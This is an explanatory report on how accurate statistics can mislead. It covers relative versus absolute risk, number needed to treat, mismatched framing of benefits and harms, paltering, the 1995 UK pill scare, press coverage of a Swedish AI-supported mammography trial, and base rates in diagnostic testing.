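# Misleading with accurate statistics: relative risk, denominators and chart design

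## Why correct numbers can mislead

A statistic is accurate but misleading when it contains no false figure yet is likely to leave a reasonable reader with a false belief. Suppose that in a drug trial 20 of 10,000 untreated people die, and 10 of 10,000 treated people die. The manufacturer can correctly write that the drug cuts the risk of death by 50%, or that it saves one life for every 1,000 people who take it. *Communicating Quantitative Risk Information*, by Skubisz, Reimer and Hoffrage, reviews experiments in which people favoured a treatment more often when they read the first kind of figure, the relative reduction in risk.

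Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* (1954) popularised the subject. In this report, the presenter is whoever chooses which figures to show and how to show them, and may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The decision-maker is the reader who must act on the figures, such as a patient deciding whether to take a drug.

### The arithmetic of one trial

In the untreated group, the risk of death is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2%. This is the baseline risk, the probability of the outcome without the treatment. In the treated group, the risk is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%. Chance alone could produce a gap of ten deaths in a trial of this size, but this example assumes that the observed risks are the true ones. Four standard measures compare these two risks.

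| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.001 ÷ 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |
| Absolute risk difference | 0.002 − 0.001 | 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.001 | 1,000 |

The number needed to treat is how many people must take the drug for one to benefit. Of 1,000 people like those in the trial, 998 would survive with or without the drug, one would die either way, and one would survive only with the drug.

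The relative figures are calculated by division, which removes the baseline risk. If 2,000 of the untreated people had died and 1,000 of the treated, the relative risk reduction would still be 50%, but the drug would save one person in every ten. Different relative reductions can also reflect the same absolute benefit. Skubisz and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening, with 4 deaths per 1,000 women without screening and 3 per 1,000 with it. The relative reduction is 25%, half the drug's figure, but the absolute difference is 1 in 1,000, the same as the drug's. A reader who saw only the relative figures would wrongly rank the drug above screening.

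The difference comes from the denominator, the total by which a count is divided to give a rate. Dividing the ten deaths the drug prevented by the 20 that would have occurred without it gives 50%, while dividing them by the 10,000 people who took it gives 0.1%.

Baseline risk also differs from the base rate, which is how common a condition or event is in a population before anyone looks at a test result or other evidence. The two can be the same number, but people use baseline risk as a starting point for judging a treatment and the base rate as one for judging a piece of evidence.

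### False, misunderstood and misleading figures

A decision-maker can reach a false belief about the drug in several ways. The manufacturer might print a false figure, such as a 70% reduction, which anyone with the trial's counts could refute. It might print all the counts accurately and clearly, and a hurried reader might still wrongly conclude that the drug saves half of the people who take it. Or it might print only the 50% reduction, without the baseline risk, because it expects readers to make that mistake.

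It is often hard to tell whether a misunderstanding is the reader's mistake or the presenter's. Skubisz and colleagues describe a survey in which researchers told pedestrians in five countries that there was a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with such weather conditions. Two-thirds of the Americans understood this, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Greece did. The most common answers in those four countries were that it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. The forecasters weren't trying to mislead anyone, but blaming the audience explains little when most of it misreads a number. The researchers pointed instead to media that seldom state what the 30% is a percentage of.

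Whether a figure is misleading depends on what somebody comes to believe from it. A doctor who knows that the baseline risk is 0.2% learns something true from "50%", but a patient who reads the same sentence and imagines that the disease kills one sufferer in five is likely to overestimate the benefit a hundredfold. Humpherson (2020), writing for the UK's statistics regulator in *Misleadingness*, sets two conditions: the hearer draws a conclusion that the statistics do not support, and a reasonable hearer would form a different view on receiving the correct information. In his invented example, a minister complains that the average court case took 3 weeks in 2010 and 10 weeks in 2019. The published figures show this, but until 2017 they excluded time when a court was adjourned. On a like-for-like basis the figures are 9 weeks and 10 weeks, and a listener who learned that would probably stop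 believing that the courts had become three times slower.

Humpherson concedes that evidence of this sort is hard to get, because it would take large surveys before and after every doubtful statement. Litigants sometimes pay for a survey. In American advertising law, according to *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*, a court will assume that a literally false claim deceived consumers, but a case against a literally true claim depends on what a significant number of consumers took it to mean. One such case concerned a home pregnancy test that estimated the number of weeks since ovulation. Doctors conventionally count from the last period, which is about two weeks earlier. The revised packaging stated the basis of the estimate, but 16.0 to 17.3% of survey respondents still believed that the estimate matched a doctor's, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *In What Way is False Advertising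 False and Why it Makes a Difference* (2016). That was enough for the appeals court to uphold the finding against the packaging.

The British regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, has since tried to define what is misleading without referring to readers' beliefs. *A new definition* covers statements that are accurate in themselves but convey something that the wider evidence does not support. It leaves out beliefs because audiences form them about what ought to happen as well as about what is the case. Two managers who hear the same statistic about staff turnover may draw opposite lessons because one thinks turnover is healthy and the other does not, and no statistic can show which of them is right.

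This is a good argument for ignoring readers' value judgements, but somebody still has to decide what a statement conveys to them. When Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said in 2023 that "debt is falling", whether he was right depended on the definition of debt, the period, and whether he meant cash or a share of national income. The regulator judged that an average person would take him to mean either that debt was already falling or that the government's decisions had lowered it. It found that neither was true. It ran no survey, so its judgement was in effect a prediction about how people would understand him, which an experiment could prove wrong.

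### Paltering

Many philosophers use "deceive" only for causing a false belief on purpose, and "mislead" for accidents as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. Paltering is the deliberate, active use of true statements to create a false impression. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, divide a lie into an intent to deceive, words that are literally false, and a listener who ends up with a false belief. A successful palter involves the same intent and false belief, but without the false words. Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, offers himself as an example. He could truthfully say that he reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship, and leave out that 10% of the pairs reach the finals and that he more often does worse. Without the 10% base rate, a listener can't tell how impressive the result is.

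*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively fails to supply a relevant fact. A manufacturer that advertises "50%" so that patients will overestimate its drug's benefit gives them a new false belief, whereas saying nothing would leave them with whatever they already believed. In the paper's negotiation experiments, people who paltered thought about whether their statements were true, while their targets thought about the impression those statements had left. When the targets learned of the deception, they judged it about as unethical as an outright lie.

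A text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the drug in the trial also causes a serious side effect in 1 user in 1,000. A leaflet might read: "Halves the risk of death. Serious side effects in only 0.1% of users." Both statements are accurate. Yet for every 1,000 people who take the drug, one avoids death and one suffers the side effect. The leaflet makes the benefit look 500 times as large as the harm because it gives the benefit as a relative risk and the harm as an absolute risk. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, call this mismatched framing and list it among the forms of biased reporting in the medical literature.

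The press release for a large European trial of prostate cancer screening correctly announced that screening can reduce deaths by 20%. In absolute terms, one fewer man died of prostate cancer for every 1,410 who took part in screening, and 48 of those 1,410 received unnecessary treatment that can cause incontinence and impotence. A reader of the release could easily have expected a larger benefit, but the release alone doesn't show whether its writers intended that.

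A regulator can more easily show that a figure misleads than that somebody paltered, because paltering involves intent. In *Misleadingness* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation dropped the speaker's intention from its test, saying that judging it is difficult, subjective and likely to cause needless controversy. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that there may be only one way to lie about a given fact but many ways to palter about it, and that a palterer who is caught can plead a misunderstanding. They conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies. They have no tally to support this, and say that one would be hard to make, but the incentives they describe are plausible.

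### The choices a presenter makes

Before a patient reads "50%", presenters have made a series of decisions. They make them in roughly this order, though they go back and forth.

1. Data. The presenter decides which trials, years and outcomes to use. The drug may look better if the count includes only deaths from the disease it treats, and worse if it includes deaths from every cause.
2. Analysis. Some patients drop out and some groups are older than others. An analyst must decide whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and defensible decisions can give different answers.
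3. Grouping. The same deaths can go into one total or into separate totals by age, sex or hospital.
4. Denominator. Ten prevented deaths are 50% of the deaths expected or 0.1% of the people treated.
5. Comparison. The presenter may set the drug against no treatment, against an older drug, or against some more familiar danger. Skubisz and colleagues note that the American risk of anthrax rose 23-fold in 2001, when someone released spores deliberately, and that it was then still only about 23 in 300 million.
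6. Wording. "Halves the risk of death" and "raises survival from 99.8% to 99.9%" describe one result. Tense matters as well. If interest rates drop between March and April but stay above their January level, the Office for Statistics Regulation accepts "rates reduced from March to April" as correct, and warns that "rates are falling" could mislead.
7. Chart. Draw the two survival rates as bars on an axis from 0 to 100% and they look identical. Start the axis at 99.7% and one bar is twice as tall as the other.

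The regulator's own list, compiled largely from past complaints, overlaps with this one. It includes selective data points, selective metrics, methods that bias the result and unsuitable chart axes. It also adds two habits that are easy to miss: giving too much weight to the newest figures, and relying on incomplete data such as early trial results.

Most of these steps have no neutral option, so a presenter cannot avoid suspicion by declining to choose. Skubisz and colleagues give the example of air crashes. Before anyone can state the risk of flying, someone must decide whether to count crashes per month or per year, and by airline, distance or size of plane. A count with no denominator is not a risk. Publishing every possible figure would not help much, because one still has to come first and a patient with ten minutes will read the headline.

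Choosing one true figure over another is not evidence of wrongdoing. There is also no list of safe figures, since a relative risk is sometimes exactly what the reader needs. A presentation can be tested by asking whether a reasonable decision-maker would change their mind on seeing the rest of the evidence. The percentage alone fails this test if a patient agrees to a drug because it "cuts the risk of death by 50%" but would have refused on seeing that the risk fell from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. A presentation that gives both the percentage and the counts will usually pass.

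## Relative risk and absolute risk

One multiplication connects the relative and absolute ways of stating a treatment's benefit. If *p* is the baseline risk and *q* is the risk with treatment, the relative risk reduction is 1 − *q*/*p*. Multiplying this by *p* gives *p* − *q*, the absolute risk difference. In words:

Absolute risk difference = relative risk reduction × baseline risk

A drug that halves a risk therefore helps some groups of patients far more than others.

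| Baseline risk | Risk with treatment | Relative risk reduction | Absolute risk difference | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 percentage points | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 |

The formula also works for harms. Understanding Uncertainty's *2845 ways to spin the Risk*, from a group of statisticians at Cambridge, uses the estimate that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day, about a large bacon sandwich, raises the risk of bowel cancer by 20%. Around 5% of people get bowel cancer in their lifetime. A 20% increase on 5% is one percentage point, so if 100 people ate the sandwich every day of their lives, there would be one extra case.

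A reader who sees only the relative figure has to supply the baseline, and even specialists can get it badly wrong. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what a 25% reduction in risk from mammography screening meant. Most of that third believed that screening would prevent 250 breast cancer deaths among every 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1. Their figure would be right only if every unscreened woman died of breast cancer.

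### Perception, intention and behaviour

In a typical experiment on this subject, researchers describe the same treatment in different formats and ask people how good it is, or whether they would take or prescribe it. *A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Presenting Treatment Benefits in Different Formats* (Covey, 2007) combined 31 experiments from 24 articles, some with patients and some with health professionals. People rated treatments more favourably when they saw a relative reduction rather than an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat. An earlier review of 40 experiments, *Describing treatment effects to patients*, had found the same.

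Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies and 83 comparisons, reports what people understood separately from what impressed them. The table gives its results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means the format named first scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
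|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person who saw the relative figure found the treatment more persuasive than about three-quarters of those who saw the absolute one. The two groups understood their figures about equally well, so the extra persuasion evidently did not come from better comprehension, although the interval for understanding is wide.

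Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) expected doctors to be harder to sway than patients, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients*. Their mail survey covered 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients, with response rates of 56% and 65%. Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an imaginary trial comparing a new drug with an old one.

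| What respondents read | Doctors rating the new drug more effective | Patients rating the new drug more effective |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived on the new drug, 94% on the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% died on the new drug, 6% on the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug cut deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three statements | 69.8% | 71.2% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. Cochrane also found no overall difference between professionals and consumers. Covey found smaller effects among physicians, but other features of those experiments largely explained the difference.

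The Geneva researchers treated people who read all three statements as the standard for an unbiased judgement. Other standards were possible, because the new drug did better in every version and a reader who took the statements literally would have rated it more effective each time. Compared with people who read all three, those who read only the relative figure had 4.4 times the odds of rating the drug favourably. An odds ratio is itself a relative measure, and it sounds more dramatic than the difference in the share of favourable ratings, which was 24 percentage points among doctors and 18 among patients.

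*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews 101 studies of people without medical training as part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project. It grades the evidence on perceived effectiveness and on intention separately. Someone can find a drug impressive without intending to take it, or intend to take it and never start. Only two usable comparisons of relative with absolute numbers measured perceived effectiveness, and in both the relative figure made it seem greater. Seventeen measured intention. In 14 of these, people were more willing to act after seeing a relative reduction, and in the other three the difference was not statistically significant. The review rates the evidence as strong for both, though there is clearly more of it for intention.

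Some of the effects on intention are large. *The effect of alternative summary statistics* reports a trial with 2,978 participants, in which people who saw the benefit of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) as a relative reduction had a "21% higher probability" of choosing to take them. The paper also gives this as one extra acceptance for every five people, so the 21% means percentage points. *What do we know about communicating risk* describes a study in which patients with high blood pressure considered treatment. Few would have refused it after seeing the relative reduction, but 23% would have refused after seeing the absolute reduction, 32% after seeing the number needed to treat, and 56% after seeing their own probability of benefit.

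These results are people's answers to questions, and none of Cochrane's 83 comparisons measured what people went on to do. That was one reason the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate overall. Benda and colleagues put intention and behaviour in a single category because so few studies had tracked behaviour. None of the Cochrane studies involved policy makers, so they don't show how a health minister would respond to the same figures.

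The effect also depends on wording. Covey found that it varied considerably between experiments, and that researchers' wording of the relative and absolute reductions explained much of the variation. In the Geneva survey, the share of doctors persuaded was about 16 percentage points higher with "4% died" than with "96% survived", although both are absolute figures. Benda and colleagues report that people worry less about side effects when told that a drug affects 3 more people in 100, on top of the 10 in 100 affected anyway, than when told that it raises the number from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100. A presenter who gives only absolute figures can therefore still make a risk look larger or smaller.

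### The 1995 pill scare

A British drug warning is the best-known case in which a relative risk seems to have changed behaviour. On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins that older pills did. According to Gigerenzer, about 1 woman in 7,000 had a clot on the previous generation of pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones, so the 100% increase amounted to one more woman in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year, at a cost to the National Health Service of £4–6 million, and argues that the panic would not have happened if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase.

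According to the BBC, official figures show that abortions in England and Wales rose from 163,600 in 1995 to 177,500 in 1996, after the rate had fallen for five years. In *Health information and health outcomes*, Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) tested whether the warning was responsible by comparing the change in conceptions around October 1995 with the change around October 1994. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by about 9% and births by 6–7%. They found no such jump after October 1996 or October 1997. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status.

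This is good evidence that the warning led to pregnancies, but the figure of 13,000 abortions is less certain. It is close to the whole rise in the annual total, so it would mean that almost nothing else contributed to the rise. A 9% rise for five months, applied to the 1995 total, gives about 6,000 extra abortions. Whether the warning caused the rest depends on how long its effect lasted, and the annual total was still rising in 1997.

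It is harder to show that the relative format caused the panic. Nobody gave a comparable group of women the absolute figures, and the warning had other faults. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) point out that the authorities issued it before the scientific papers had appeared, and that many doctors received their official letter only after the media had reported the story. Some doctors may therefore have known no more than the worried women who rang them. The committee may also have given the absolute risk. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reported that the committee had announced a number of cases per 10,000 women. If so, the figures that Gigerenzer recommends were available and the panic happened anyway, perhaps because "twice the risk" made a better headline.

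Researchers also disagree about how many women gave up the pill. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, examined prescriptions at 100 general practices. Six months after the warning, the proportion of women with a prescription for any pill had fallen by only 3.5%. The main change was that women switched types, with the share of pill users on third-generation pills falling from 53.4% to 18.1%. But a prescription does not show that a woman took the tablets. A survey in Bristol found that 12% had stopped immediately, and a government study reported by The Independent put the national figure at perhaps one user in twenty. Martin and colleagues also warn that the pill can fail when women switch types incorrectly, so some of the pregnancies may have occurred because women followed the committee's advice incorrectly.

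The committee seems to have been right about the doubled risk, although Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved it. One analysis of a large database of British patients found no difference between the pills, but another analysis of the same database, which the Guttmacher Institute summarised in 2001, corrected several weaknesses in the method. It found 37 to 41 clots a year per 100,000 users of third-generation pills, against 20 to 23 for older pills containing the hormone levonorgestrel. The age-adjusted ratio was 1.9. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, also treats the higher risk as established. Women who switched pills without a gap therefore probably lowered their risk slightly, but those who stopped and became pregnant did not, because pregnancy raises the risk of a clot more than either pill does.

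### Mismatched framing

The pill warning concerned a single harm. A presenter describing both benefits and harms can also use a different measure for each, as in the invented leaflet that gave a drug's benefit as a relative risk and its side effect as an absolute one.

Understanding Uncertainty gives an example about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Women who took it had about 49% fewer breast cancer diagnoses, while their annual rate of uterine cancer was 30 per 10,000, compared with 8 per 10,000 on a placebo. The benefit is given as a relative change and the harm as absolute rates. In relative terms, the drug nearly quadrupled the rate of uterine cancer, which sounds much worse than 22 extra cases per 10,000. Readers cannot convert the 49% to an absolute reduction because the figures do not include the rate of breast cancer without the drug, so they cannot tell whether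 the drug prevented more cancers than it caused.

Some official advice to the public also gives benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute risks. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* quotes the US Preventive Services Task Force on sigmoidoscopy, in which a doctor examines the lower bowel through a tube. The task force reported that screening cut the risk of death by 59%, and that about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations with a rigid instrument perforated the bowel. The same article reports that cancer screening guidelines used mismatched figures about half the time, and that harms were more likely than benefits to be described with words of uncertainty. Understanding Uncertainty reports mismatched figures in a third of studies published in the *British Medical Journal*.

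Reporting benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms can be unintentional. Trial reports often give a relative figure for the main outcome, which is usually the benefit, but only counts for the side effects, so an author who copies both figures reproduces the mismatch.

Leaving out the absolute risk altogether is more common. Schwartz and colleagues examined 222 articles published in six leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, all with study designs that allowed absolute risks to be calculated directly. The abstract gave only a relative measure in 68% of them, a figure that *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* also reports. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (2020) suggests some improvement. Of the 207 treatment trials it covers, all from leading journals, 85 gave a relative measure alone in the abstract, 74 an absolute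 measure alone and 38 just the raw data. Only six gave both a ratio and a difference.

### The 12% reduction in the Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows how easily a relative figure can be reported without its context. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the image. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

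| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers with AI support | 82 of 53,043 women, or 1.55 per 1,000 |
| Interval cancers with standard reading | 93 of 52,872 women, or 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Relative risk | 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Absolute difference | 0.21 fewer per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more) |

The relative reduction is 12% and the absolute difference is about one woman in 4,800. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which credits The Lancet as its source, led with the 12% and gave the counts further down, but included no measure of uncertainty. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), from the company that makes the software, put "12% reduction" in its headline. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reported "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

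The decrease was not statistically significant. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A 12% reduction is still the best single estimate, but the trial did not establish that there was any reduction.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial mainly to test non-inferiority, meaning whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so AI support passed. On a secondary measure, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The article on ecancer calls this "a 9% increase", which is the relative change; the absolute change is 6.7 percentage points. An earlier analysis found that AI support cut the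 radiologists' reading work by 44%. The case for the software is therefore reasonable without the headline figure, since it saves labour and finds more cancers at screening, with no sign that it misses many more.

Restating the 12% as 0.21 per 1,000 would have corrected readers' sense of how large the effect was, but not how certain it was. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* showed both by printing the absolute difference with its confidence interval.

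### When relative measures are the better choice

Relative risk can mislead, but it is more useful than absolute risk for some purposes, most obviously when a doctor applies a trial's results to patients unlike those in the trial.

Suppose a trial recruits very sick people, and the drug cuts their risk of death from 20% to 10%. A doctor wants to know what it would do for a patient whose risk is 2%. Subtracting the trial's absolute difference of 10 percentage points would give a risk of minus 8%, which is impossible. Applying the relative reduction of 50% gives 1%, which may well be right. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, note that relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. The relative reduction is therefore the natural one to apply to a different population, and multiplying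 it by the patient's own baseline risk gives the absolute reduction that matters for the decision. Relative effects are more consistent only on average, so a doctor still needs some reason to think that the drug works similarly in milder cases.

Relative measures also help researchers decide whether an exposure causes a disease. According to *Statins in the Cause and Prevention of Cancer*, the statistician Jerome Cornfield introduced them into clinical research in the 1950s while studying tobacco and lung cancer. Cornfield thought that absolute and relative measures each had a purpose, and that relative measures helped in judging whether an apparent effect might not be causal. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a hidden trait could explain this instead of smoking only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. A high ratio therefore rules out many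 alternative explanations, while the absolute difference provides no such test.

A different argument is that small absolute risks add up across a large population. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* points out that more than 150 million women were using the pill in 2019, so even a slight increase in a serious side effect affects many women. One extra clot per 7,000 women means about 140 more clots for every million who take a third-generation pill instead of an older one. A woman choosing a contraceptive could reasonably ignore an added risk of 1 in 7,000, but a regulator deciding which pill doctors should prescribe first could not, especially when a safer pill works as well.

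The 140 extra clots are a good reason not to dismiss a risk as "only 1 in 7,000". They are not a reason to prefer relative figures, since the total comes from multiplying the absolute difference by the number of users. "Twice the risk" would be equally true if the pill caused one extra clot in the whole country. A regulator needs both the absolute difference and the size of the population, but a company that wants to play down a side effect has a reason to give only the absolute difference.

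### Reporting both, and the number needed to treat

The usual advice is to report relative and absolute figures together. CONSORT, a guideline for reports of randomised trials, recommends this, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*. The Geneva survey supports the advice. Among doctors who read all three statements, 69.8% rated the new drug more effective, almost the same as the 68.3% of those who read only the two death rates. Reading all three seems to have cancelled the effect of "cut deaths by a third".

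The studies reviewed by Benda and colleagues are less encouraging. A relative reduction strengthened people's intentions whether it appeared alone or beside other statistics. In one well-conducted study, people thought a treatment was more effective when the relative reduction was added to a pair of percentages, although they could have calculated it from those percentages. The results may differ from Geneva's because respondents there could weigh the relative figure against survival rates, which make the benefit look small. Giving both relative and absolute figures probably reduces the distortion without removing it.

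Cochrane's case against giving relative figures alone holds however readers react to them, because people can compare a benefit with a harm only when both are on the same scale, and absolute risks provide one. For the drug in the table at the start of this section, a presenter could write that out of 1,000 people like the patient, 20 die without the drug and 10 die with it, and also give the side effects per 1,000. The presenter could then add that the drug halves the risk, which tells the patient little more but is useful to a doctor, who can apply it to someone with a different baseline risk.

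The number needed to treat is attractive because it expresses an absolute measure as a single whole number, which is also convenient for budgets. If a drug costs £50 a patient and 1,000 people must take it to prevent one death, each death prevented costs £50,000. But it has worked badly as a way of informing patients. The Cochrane reviewers found that people understood it less well than either relative or absolute reductions, possibly because a larger number means a smaller benefit. Benda and colleagues found that it prompted weaker intentions than most other formats. Weaker intentions are not a fault in themselves, since the aim is to inform people and a treatment may deserve a lukewarm response. In Cochrane's figures, the number needed to treat and the absolute reduction also hardly differed in persuasiveness, so much of the former's apparent weakness may come from comparing it with relative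 figures.

A number needed to treat of 1,000 can describe a fall in risk from 0.2% to 0.1% or from 50.1% to 50%, so it hides the baseline risk just as a relative risk does. It also means little without a period of time. In Cochrane's example, 20 people must take an osteoporosis drug for three years to prevent one hip fracture, and readers of a leaflet that omitted the three years could not judge the effort involved.

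The number needed to treat is even harder to interpret when the true difference might be zero, because it is one divided by that difference and so might be infinite. *Blood Component Therapy and Coagulopathy in Trauma* explains that the confidence interval then covers two separate ranges, one for benefit and one for harm, with infinity between them. In the Swedish trial, the best estimate is that 4,800 women would need AI-supported screening for one to avoid an interval cancer. The confidence interval runs from 1,400 women for each cancer avoided, up through infinity, and back down to 3,600 women for each cancer added. Few patients could make sense of that, whereas "between 0.7 fewer and 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women" contains the same information and is much easier to read.

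## Missing base rates and chosen denominators

A company can truthfully advertise a screening test as "90% sensitive" if the test detects 90% of people who have the disease. But someone who tests positive needs to know the probability that they are ill, which depends on the base rate. An advertisement that omits the base rate is therefore incomplete in the same way as one that gives a relative risk without the baseline risk.

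### What a positive test means

Suppose 1% of the people screened are ill. The test is positive for 90% of ill people and, wrongly, for 9% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the results would typically look like this.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Well | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill, about 9%. A patient who took "90% sensitive" to mean a 90% chance of being ill would overestimate the risk about tenfold.

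Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In the formula, P(ill | positive) is the probability that someone who tested positive is ill.

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) ÷ P(positive)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The denominator adds the true and false positives, giving 0.009 + (0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0981. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives 0.092. The result is low because the 9% false alarm rate, though much smaller than the 90% detection rate, applies to 990 of every 1,000 people rather than ten.

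The company could also truthfully call the test "91% accurate", because it gives the right result for 910 of the 1,000 people. But a doctor who told everyone they were well, without testing anyone, would be right 99% of the time. The company could also say that "a positive result makes illness nine times as likely", which is true but leaves out the 1% baseline. The test can still be useful, because a rise from 1% to 9% in the chance of illness may well justify a further examination, and only one of the 902 people who test negative is ill.

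A positive result from the same test can be much more reliable in one population than in another. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an illustration from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, of a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, a positive result is correct 2.0% of the time. If 1,000 in 10,000 have it, a positive result is correct 81.6% of the time.

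Sensitivity is still the right figure for a laboratory choosing between two tests. It does not change just because a disease becomes rarer, so a doctor can combine it with the base rate among their own patients, much as they apply a relative risk to a patient's own baseline.

However, printing the base rate may not be enough. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, with the base rate and both properties of the test stated as percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. The researchers also asked participants how certain they were, and combined certainty and correctness in a score from −4 (certain and wrong) to +4 (certain and right). Physicians did not score significantly higher than students. The average across both groups was −0.73, which the researchers interpret as a sign of firmly held misconceptions.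 But many participants were probably hesitant, because with so many wrong answers, a confident group would have averaged well below −0.73.

### Natural frequencies

The table of 1,000 people uses natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group divided first into ill and well and then by test result. A reader needs only two of its numbers, 9 and 89, because the counts already reflect the base rate.

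Psychologists have compared natural frequencies with percentages since the 1990s. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports an experiment with medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports one with managers.

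| Participants | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 19.7% | 38.8% |

Natural frequencies help, but in all three rows most answers were still wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again. They suspect people picked up this habit at school, since German textbooks tend to solve such problems with probabilities even when the question gives counts.

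Accuracy also depends on things other than format. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that accuracy with natural frequencies typically ranges from 20% to 50%, and that training, diagrams and skill with numbers improve performance with percentages too. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, and that 87% could after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. This result is for trained doctors, so it doesn't show how well an untrained patient would understand a leaflet.

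Natural frequencies may also work better for some problems than others. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) regard them as the gold standard for a single test but suspect they are less suitable when a patient has several tests in a row. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (2026) concludes that no single intervention has worked consistently across tasks, formats and populations.

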